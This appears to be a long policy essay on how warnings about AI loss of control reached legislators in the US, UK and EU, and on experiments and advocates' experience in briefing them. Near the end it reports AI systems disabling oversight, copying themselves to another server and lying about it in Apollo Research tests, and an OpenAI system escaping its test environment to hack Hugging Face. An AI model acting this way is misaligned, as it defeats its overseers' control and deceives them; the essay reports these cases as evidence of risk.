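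Hansen and Hiregowdara don't propose policies, which probably makes it easier to get invitations from both parties. Their simulations can use existing tools to demonstrate fraud and disinformation. But in a later simulation, on biological attacks, the presenters have to persuade people of a harm they can't actually demonstrate, and loss of control would be even harder to stage.

### London and Brussels

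In Britain, the expert warnings reached the prime minister quickly. Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety. The same month, his government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April warning of a race to "God-like AI".

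In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in full and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this now. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the European Union. It recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named unintended problems of control as one source of it. The declaration was not binding, but Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent institute for testing advanced models. Each of these steps can be traced to researchers and company heads, while no comparable evidence links them to a minister's own use of a chatbot.

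By November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, EU governments were already discussing how to fill the gap on general-purpose systems in the European Commission's draft AI Act. They agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, but had negotiated its provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out.

It probably raised the stakes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose specific duties on the makers of large models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. Under the compromise of December 2023, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behavior, report serious incidents and protect the models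 from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its preamble lists problems of control among the risks, in almost the same words as the Bletchley declaration.

### How much was due to ChatGPT?

At the May hearing, Altman offered his own version of the claim that direct use prepares politicians. He said OpenAI released its systems while they were still weak and imperfect so that people and institutions could have "contact with reality" and work out what rules they needed. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly. His theory could be right even though OpenAI also earned money from these releases, but it is difficult to test because so much else happened at the same time.

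| Date | Event | What it could have changed by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Image generators reach the public | Fake pictures become a familiar problem |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone can try a general AI system |
| February 2023 | Bing preview | The press reports hostile, unplanned replies |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A much better model arrives within four months |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Researchers ask governments to intervene |
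| 1 May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | A founder of the field changes his mind |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies | A company head asks for licensing |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Politicians can cite experts on extinction |

Some of these events would have happened without ChatGPT. Altman testified that OpenAI waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so training must have ended by mid-September 2022, well before ChatGPT came out. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. Bengio attributed his change of mind to recent advances in the technology, which specialists could follow without a public chatbot. The same technical progress may well have led to both ChatGPT and the warnings.

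On the other hand, ChatGPT almost certainly gave the warnings a bigger audience, because newspapers had more reason to put a letter about AI on the front page when millions of readers had tried the product. If one counts this publicity, ChatGPT's total effect on politicians was larger than the effect of their using it. The two effects can even be opposite. A legislator might become a little less worried after an hour with a chatbot and much more worried after reading about Hinton, whom she would never have read about otherwise.

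Better-timed surveys would separate some of these causes. The survey of local officials that found more support for regulation compared spring 2022 with May and June 2023. Every event in the table, except possibly the last few days' news, happened between or during its two waves. Monthly interviews could have shown whether opinion moved in January and February 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4 and the letter.

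The House's licenses were another missed opportunity. Administrators asked for reports on usage, but they could have assigned the first 40 licenses by lottery among interested offices and then asked all of those offices, with or without a license, the same questions about risk. Even then, they would have measured only the effect of the paid version, since staffers without a license could use the free one at home.

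Italy came closest to a natural experiment on whether expert warnings or continued use of ChatGPT mattered more to public opinion. Action by its data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, just after the pause letter, but Italians could still read the same warnings as their neighbors. If opinion had moved equally in Italy and Spain that month, it would suggest that the warnings mattered more. The comparison would still be rough, because Italians had already had four months with ChatGPT, some got around the block, and the block itself made news.

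Without such data, the best evidence is the reasons politicians gave. Hawley said public awareness made the hearing possible. The senators who described their own tests talked about copyright, elections and staff work, while Blumenthal and Sunak cited experts when they spoke of extinction. These are only a handful of politicians, and politicians don't always know or admit what persuaded them. But the pattern suggests that ChatGPT put AI on the political agenda and experts added the risk of extinction.

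### Hype, distraction and self-interest

Critics thought that politicians had become too receptive to warnings about AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, spoke at the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) argued that phrases such as "God-like AI" tell a story of scientific hubris and polarize the debate without adding facts. She compared the fear to earlier fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that the press nicknamed the "God machine". Some physicists published papers on whether it could produce black holes, and its operators still answer questions about the end of the world on their website. No catastrophe followed, and stopping the research would have been a mistake.

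The collider comparison is a good criticism of the vocabulary but a weaker criticism of the risk argument. Physicists had a strong reason to think the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with greater energies for billions of years. There is no similar record for machines more capable than people. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed the extinction statement, whereas the warnings about the collider didn't come from its builders.

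Omaar told senators that because experts disagreed and policymakers couldn't tell which of them were right, policymakers would have to contend with the potential risks. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define general AI, test for it, and prepare a plan in case someone built it. She doubted that an international scientific panel like the one on climate change would work as well, because research on AI safety was too new to support a solid consensus. But if the argument about loss of control is right, a warning from her institute may come too late, because general AI would already exist.

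Other critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people already suffer. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Sunak that it had shut out the people AI affected most. That complaint was largely fair. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether attention to one kind of risk reduces concern about another. The legislation of 2023 gives the distraction argument little support, because the AI Act kept its rules on recruitment and policing when lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models.

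The charge that companies gained from talk of catastrophe is stronger. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps to sell it. Licensing could also protect established companies. Marcus warned the senators about regulation that looks serious but mainly keeps out small competitors. Hawley, who preferred to let people sue, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Montgomery said that debate about a new agency shouldn't delay holding companies responsible for the harm they were already causing.

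Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that startups, researchers and open-source projects should have room to work. Such a threshold spares small companies only until they become serious rivals. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI, which had called for regulation in Washington, had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act by keeping general-purpose systems like its own out of the high-risk category.

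Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the other signatories. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak out, and Bengio and Russell were professors who asked for stricter rules than any company had proposed. The companies also disagreed with each other. IBM opposed a licensing agency, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear of extinction. Senators who suspected Altman's motives could still accept Bengio's argument and reject the licensing plan, as Hawley did when he asked for a right to sue.

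## Experiments on how to present AI risk

The best experiment on how legislators respond to messages about AI took place a year before ChatGPT's release and measured whether they clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Researchers have since tested many arguments about AI risk on the public, but no published experiment appears to have tested arguments about loss of control or extinction on legislators. Most advice about presenting these arguments to politicians therefore comes from studies of other people or other topics.

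### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Some offices received a story about AI, some received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about technological and economic competition and the other about ethics. All the emails invited the offices to a webinar for state legislators that December.

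In an article about the experiment, Schiff and Schiff mention two of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Neither story required the reader to believe that a machine could escape human control.

The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 34 percent higher among offices that received a story than in the control group, and 28 percent higher among those that received expert information. The ethics and competition versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

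These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on what share of control offices engaged, which the paper's abstract doesn't give. If the share was 5 percent and each of the three kinds of email went to about 2,430 offices, then about 122 offices would have engaged in the control group, 156 with expert information and 163 with a story. A gap of seven offices between stories and expert information could easily be chance, and so could a gap of 30. With numbers like these, stories could be moderately better or worse than expert information, so the experiment's finding of no difference doesn't show that they work equally well.

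A click is also weak evidence of persuasion. It shows that somebody in the office, perhaps a staffer, was curious enough to open a link. That person may have read only two lines or disagreed with all of it. The comparison also favored the emails about AI, because a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to open than a think tank's website. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but people usually attend to learn about a subject before taking a position on it.

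The effect may be smaller today. Schiff and Schiff found that offices in states with no AI legislation engaged more, which suggests that the emails worked partly because the subject was new. By 2024 states were passing dozens of AI laws a year, and an email about AI now competes with many others. Legislators can also weigh a story against their own use of chatbots. But they have more reason to open the email when voters are asking about AI. The experiment can't show which of these changes matters more.

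Offices in legislatures with more staff, higher salaries and longer sessions also engaged much more. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most, but are the hardest to reach by email.

The result for stories has some support from another field. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials in which state and federal policymakers received emails with fact sheets on substance use, with or without a personal story. The recipients were already active on the subject, so these trials provide little evidence about legislators who think a problem is imaginary.

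### Research briefs during the pandemic

People who write to legislators are often told to be brief, timely and relevant. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested SCOPE, a program built on that advice, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 US state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries and 1,016 to receive none.

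Over 13 months, researchers sent legislators in the first group and their staffers up to 75 short emails, one or two a week. An email typically introduced the author, explained why the subject mattered then, linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet and offered to answer questions. The researchers picked subjects that several legislative staffers were already asking about, such as the pandemic's effect on drug overdoses. Each mailing led to an average of about two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

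To measure the effect, Scott and colleagues searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases that suggest the use of research, such as "data shows". Legislators in the email group wrote 24 percent more posts with these phrases than the control group did (95 percent interval, 4 to 48 percent). The absolute change was small, from an average of 1.36 such posts per legislator in the control group to 1.59 in the email group over 16 months. About 70 percent of all the legislators wrote none. The 24 percent estimate is higher than the 17 percent difference between the raw averages because it comes from a statistical model that allows for legislators who never post.

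This is better evidence than a click because the legislators changed what they said in public. But Scott and colleagues didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so the legislators may have used the research badly. The control group got no emails, so the trial can't separate the effects of brevity, timing and the offer of a conversation. A long report sent at the wrong moment might have done just as well. Scott and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other subjects or periods. In 2020 every legislator needed something to say about the pandemic, and few have felt the same pressure to talk about AI.

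As a side effect, legislators who received the emails wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. The paper's abstract reports a 31 percent drop, but the results give a ratio of 0.31, which means a drop of 69 percent. Such posts were rare in both groups. Scott and colleagues suggest that the briefs may have made the existing research seem sufficient. A steady supply of confident fact sheets about AI might similarly make research on controlling it look unnecessary, which could make it harder to persuade governments to pay for that research.

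Tailoring a message to a legislator's state doesn't always increase engagement in both parties. When researchers emailed state legislators about childhood trauma, including economic data for the recipient's state increased engagement among Democrats but not among Republicans.

A few experiments have come closer to measuring legislative decisions. Scott and colleagues cite one in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. In four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced lawmakers more than a citizen advocate or a professional lobbyist did. If this also holds for AI, an advocate may gain more by convincing a committee's staff than by improving a speech to its members.

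### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Some critics said in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

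Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how much reading about existential risks changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

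| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Significant after correction for the number of tests.*

Only one of these results suggests that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In the other rows, concern about immediate harms stayed the same or rose, so people can evidently worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software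 or false news.

The five alarming headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When participants in June answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was not significant after correction. Even after reading about extinction, participants remained more concerned about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey of the same participants, so the effect may have disappeared within days.

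A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time, so an hour of a hearing spent on runaway machines leaves less time for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, makes a similar distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

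### Jobs, children and extinction compared

Campaigners also want to know which danger to mention first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times in all with different sets, so each person saw each message about three times on average. This method prevents people from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages separately.

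Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The order varied somewhat between groups. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children did well whatever their wording, but one sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so other sentences about extinction might also have scored differently.

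Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to win public support for regulation, and that talking about existential risk doesn't work. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them or measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. People may have picked the messages about jobs because they already agreed with them. They could rank a message about extinction last and still learn more from it, since most of them had thought about extinction less.

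The focus groups also suggest that even the most compelling of 18 messages could fail to lead anyone to write to a legislator. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Asking people which message would be most likely to make them act is also a poor substitute for counting the letters they send.

Messages about jobs also did well in a much larger set of tests. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. The example script says that corporations will use AI to fire everyone, then promises guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing. Viewers may have been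 responding to the promises, and the tests measured support for a party, so they don't show whether anyone became more worried about AI.

The script also claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, the think tank that Hodan Omaar represented at the Senate's doomsday forum, objects that the figure has no credible empirical basis. ITIF is right that testing an ad with an unsupported number tells us little about how well an accurate ad would work. An advocate who repeated the number in a legislator's office would risk losing the trust of any staffer who checked it.

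### Experts, real incidents and analogies

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 was meant to persuade people through the authority of its signatories. Polls on the sentence don't measure whether that worked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with its wording in July 2023, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. To measure the effect of the names, a pollster would need to show the sentence with signatures to some people and without them to others.

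The focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 come closest to comparing expert warnings with real events. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

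This result is promising because it suggests that an event can persuade people when famous names could not. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. News coverage had also changed by August. The incident may explain most of the difference, but these groups can't show how much. Participants also started naming films such as "The Terminator" after hearing about the incident. Such films helped politicians dismiss the risk in 2018, but here they seem to have helped people picture something real.

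Conservatives in the groups accepted specific rules more readily than the general idea of "more regulation." Some conservative men worried that China would not limit itself if the United States did, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. These reactions are a useful hint for anyone briefing Republican legislators, but a legislator who knows what such an agreement would involve may react differently.

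The only test of an analogy seems to be a small pilot by Noah Wilson, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people are concerned about AI risk. Wilson randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts: a list of experts' warnings, an explanation of why an AI system might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about a young person in charge of a business, or a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

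After reading for about three minutes, 79 percent of the 100 participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. The story about losing control had the highest average score for increased concern and the explanation of literal goals had the lowest, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Only 25 people read each text, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. There was no control group, and participants reported how much their own views had changed, which makes it more likely that they gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. If a larger study found the same order, it would be awkward for advocates, because the text that explained the reasoning behind the argument about loss of control was the least persuasive.

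Some advice about staffers comes from simulations of them. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* describes a service that tests messages on 17 simulated audiences, including policymakers' staff. In its example, a claim about AI companies' election spending loses its details as people repeat it, until it sounds like any other complaint about money in politics. This is a reasonable warning about how information travels through an office, but a simulation can only reflect assumptions about how staffers think. Safe to Say acknowledges that its method isn't a poll or a prediction.

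### Common advice and the evidence for it

Groups that already email hundreds of offices could test much of this advice cheaply by randomly choosing the opening argument for each office and recording which offices agree to meet, ask for more information or later support a bill. There are no known tests on legislators for several of the most common recommendations.

| Advice | Evidence from legislators | Evidence from the public |
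|---|---|---|
| Tell a story | 34% more engagement than with background on the sender, but no clear advantage over facts (Schiff and Schiff); not tested with stories about loss of control | A story about losing control scored highest in a tiny pilot, possibly by chance (Wilson) |
| Give expert information | 28% more engagement than with background on the sender (Schiff and Schiff) | No direct comparison with a message that lacks it |
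| Cite famous experts' warnings | **Never tested** | Fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, in focus groups without random assignment (Engagious) |
| Describe a real AI incident | A wrongful arrest was one of the stories that drew engagement (Schiff and Schiff); **never tested** with an AI system escaping control | Seemed to make catastrophe plausible, but other parts of the script changed too (Engagious) |
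| Use an analogy | **Never tested** | 25 readers and no clear difference from other texts (Wilson) |
| Lead with near-term harm | **Never tested** against extinction | People found messages about jobs and children more compelling, but nobody measured a change of opinion (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
| Avoid extinction because it distracts from present harms | **Never tested** | No consistent loss of concern about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi) |
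| Stress competition rather than ethics | No difference in engagement (Schiff and Schiff) | No direct comparison |
| Be brief, timely and relevant | 24% more posts with research language, about COVID-19 and as part of a package (Scott and colleagues); **never tested** on AI | No direct comparison |

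## What people who brief legislators report

No experiment has tested arguments about loss of control on legislators, but some advocates who made these arguments in person have written about how it went. Of two unusually detailed accounts, one covers the US Congress in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and the other the UK's parliaments from late 2024. Both advocates met less skepticism than they expected. They also found that few listeners knew how AI systems work, and that people who accepted a warning about extinction often had no idea what to do about it.

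### Congressional staffers in 2023

The American account is an interview, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus (formerly Akash) and hath, both pseudonyms. In early 2023 Orpheus was working on policy for the Center for AI Safety and wanted to know how Congress would react to his ideas for overseeing the most advanced AI. He first consulted people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person told him not to go.

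Orpheus sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy and got 50 to 70 meetings in two months, mostly with junior and mid-level staffers. He doubts he could have got so many on any other subject. Another advocate had tried to interest Washington in AI risk in 2018 and failed, so Washington had probably become more receptive. But Orpheus arrived in the same weeks as Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, so we can't tell from his experience how much of the interest was due to ChatGPT.

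The typical staffer told Orpheus that AI was important but so were a hundred other things, and was grateful to meet someone who would explain what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced ones. Most had no firm opinion about extinction, which Orpheus had expected them to dismiss as science fiction, and some volunteered that they worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in "The Terminator". They were glad somebody was working on the problem but didn't plan to do so themselves.

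About one office in ten was considering AI legislation, which would be five to seven of the offices he visited. He counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. By that strict standard, 6 to 8 percent of his meetings succeeded, although nearly all were friendly.

Many staffers asked Orpheus whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he described, but he had a paper of more than 20 pages instead. A busy staffer can pass a two-page bill to a colleague the same afternoon, but would need days to turn a long paper into legal text. Orpheus concluded that he should have brought a short bill, a one-page summary and business cards.

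When he reviewed the interview later, he changed some of his advice. He thought policymakers no longer needed to be told that AI mattered for national security, because they had accepted that. He recommended explaining specific dangers, especially AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and making a concrete request of a particular agency or office.

His reason is that Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to develop it before its adversaries do. Legislators who learn only that AI is powerful and dangerous may therefore decide that the United States should build it faster, which is roughly what Ted Cruz concluded in both 2016 and 2025. Building faster makes sense if the danger is that China uses the technology against Americans, but it doesn't help if the danger is that nobody can control the system, whoever builds it. Orpheus added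 that US officials will judge even an international agreement by American interests, so arguments about humanity's interests may not persuade them.

### UK parliamentarians from 2024

García Martínez, who heard the remark about chicken recipes, had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians for ControlAI by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Going by impression rather than a test, she judged that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, meaning they occasionally used a chatbot for something basic. If she is roughly right, most of these politicians had used a chatbot within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release but had learned little about how the technology works.

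García Martínez explained in her replies to readers that when she described loss of control, some listeners still assumed an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. She later found parliamentarians very surprised to learn that nobody had programmed systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. They could have learned from chatbots that invent facts that AI systems do things nobody programmed, but people can evidently see many such errors and still think of them as ordinary bugs.

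Few of these politicians had anyone to correct them. García Martínez found that members of the Commons typically had three to five staffers, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and that some peers had none. Several members and staffers told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions".

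Like Orpheus, García Martínez got many of her meetings by writing to strangers, and she kept writing when they didn't answer. Nobody was angry about the follow-ups, and some people thanked her. Both advocates warn that the people they met were too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so the advocates looked for more tangible signs that it had been useful, such as an introduction to a colleague. García Martínez mainly measured success by whether a parliamentarian publicly backed ControlAI's campaign statement, and one in three did.

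The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts useful specialized AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

García Martínez accurately describes supporters as acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk, but this is weaker than believing that it does. The sentence about extinction only reports what experts said, so a parliamentarian could sign while thinking them badly mistaken. Signing does commit the signer to the claim about national security. The last part suits Labour members who want their government to keep a promise, and opposition members who want to point out that it hasn't.

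Even so, the word "extinction" seems to have had some downside. When ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and members, they all predicted that nobody would sign it, but more than 100 had by February 2026. ControlAI lists among its supporters Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who distanced his committee from Elon Musk in 2018 but no longer needs to keep that much distance from the subject.

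### ControlAI's later results

García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, 14 of them for staffers alone. Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reports that by March 2026 the organization said about one in two briefed UK lawmakers went on to support its campaign. An assessment by lgonza (2026) and a co-author gives the most precise figure, 48.5 percent.

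The assessment by lgonza and the co-author is not independent. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied data and could comment on the draft. They disclose all this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check some of the numbers.

The 48.5 percent covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and excludes those who signed without one. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK and had 125 supporters. If 160 of these were first meetings with different lawmakers, they would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 supporters would have signed some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 supporters to emails from constituents alone. Others may have signed after a colleague recommended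 the campaign. A sizable minority of the supporters may therefore never have heard the argument in a meeting.

The rate also seems to have risen over time. If one in three of the first 70 lawmakers signed, that is about 23 signatures, which would leave 55 from the next 90 meetings, or around 60 percent. According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and members found it easier to sign beside people they trusted. That may explain the rise, though the briefings may also have improved. A lawmaker who comes on a friend's recommendation is already more likely to agree, so the later rate is weaker evidence of how persuasive the argument is.

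Even the early meetings were with people who had chosen to attend. ControlAI's published rates leave out everyone who ignored its emails, so they don't imply that half of a randomly chosen parliament would sign. lgonza estimates that the 125 supporters are about 8.9 percent of all UK parliamentarians, including those in the devolved legislatures, a figure that doesn't depend on who accepted a meeting.

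lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others, including a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, the People's Pledge. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three full-time staff, and the People's Pledge gained 87. But all 87 were members of the Commons, while ControlAI's supporters included only about 46. Counting members of the Commons alone, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year. That is still respectable for a small group without connections and with an unfamiliar subject, and it is probably fairer to compare campaigns this way, because the Commons decides what becomes law.

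| Country | Briefings | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 160 meetings by May 2026, with about three staff | 125 supporters |
| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about nine months, with one staff member | Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence |
| US | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months, with 1.2 staff | No count of supporters |

These figures come from lgonza and the co-author. Andrea also credits ControlAI's work for the Canadian hearings, where he and a colleague testified. According to ControlAI's page on its American work, the organization has since given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. It also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, but neither number measures whether anyone in Congress was persuaded.

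Growth in the number of UK supporters may have slowed. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster, but at the end of July Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125 supporters, almost the same number as in May. Fortune may have been using an old figure.

### A 45-minute briefing

García Martínez's briefings lasted 45 minutes. She describes what they included but doesn't give a timetable. A meeting based on her advice could run as follows.

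García Martínez devotes the first eight minutes of a briefing to the parliamentarian. She has already looked up what he has said about AI in Parliament, and she asks what he has used it for and what worries him about it. If he once asked a chatbot for a recipe and was disappointed, she knows that he has no reason yet to think AI could be dangerous. If he was surprised that it could write a speech in his style, she can start from that. She also asks because people like to talk about their work and she hopes to work with him again. She learned from a colleague to accept an offer of coffee even when the queue is long and time is short.

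The briefer then spends about five minutes showing that serious people are worried. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how and has no reason to trust a campaigner's answer. Instead, she reads out the one-sentence statement of 2023 and hands over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians recognize names on it and are sometimes surprised that the people building AI signed. She can then ask what made these people worried, which the listener also wants to know.

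The answer takes the longest, perhaps twelve minutes, because this is where the parliamentarian has the most to learn before the argument makes sense. García Martínez says "AI is grown, not built," meaning that a model's abilities come from training and not from code that engineers wrote. She quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as guessing that people understand maybe 3 percent of how these systems work. The briefer then explains that companies are also building agents, which pursue goals with little supervision. The parliamentarian needs both points first to understand why an agent might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. García Martínez avoids terms like "frontier systems", and wants the parliamentarian to be able to repeat the argument to a constituent who asks why he signed.

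The next five minutes of the briefing cover one documented case. In 2025 García Martínez used tests by the research group Apollo Research, in which models were given a goal and found documents suggesting that their developers planned to replace them. Some models tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server, and some then gave false answers about what they had done. A careful briefer would add that the researchers had invented the situation, which limits what the tests show. A briefer in late 2026 would have a stronger example in the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody staged that attack.

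The comparison with other industries takes about five minutes to explain. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before they sell a new medicine, so AI developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. García Martínez states this as a formal argument with two premises, that AI resembles other high-risk industries and that those industries face strict standards. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

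The first premise is the most open to challenge. Engineers can calculate a bridge's strength, but there is no agreed test for whether an advanced AI system is safe. Requiring proof of safety before release could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems. ControlAI would welcome that, but a parliamentarian who accepts the bridge comparison may not realize that he could be agreeing to a ban. The same may be true of many of the 87 percent of Britons who supported such a requirement in a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned.

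The last ten minutes of a briefing are for questions and one specific request. García Martínez learned to include a request from a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He said he could go home very aware and still not know what to do. She now mentions possible actions earlier. A member acting alone can sign a statement, ask a minister a question or introduce the briefer to a colleague, but can't create a regulator.

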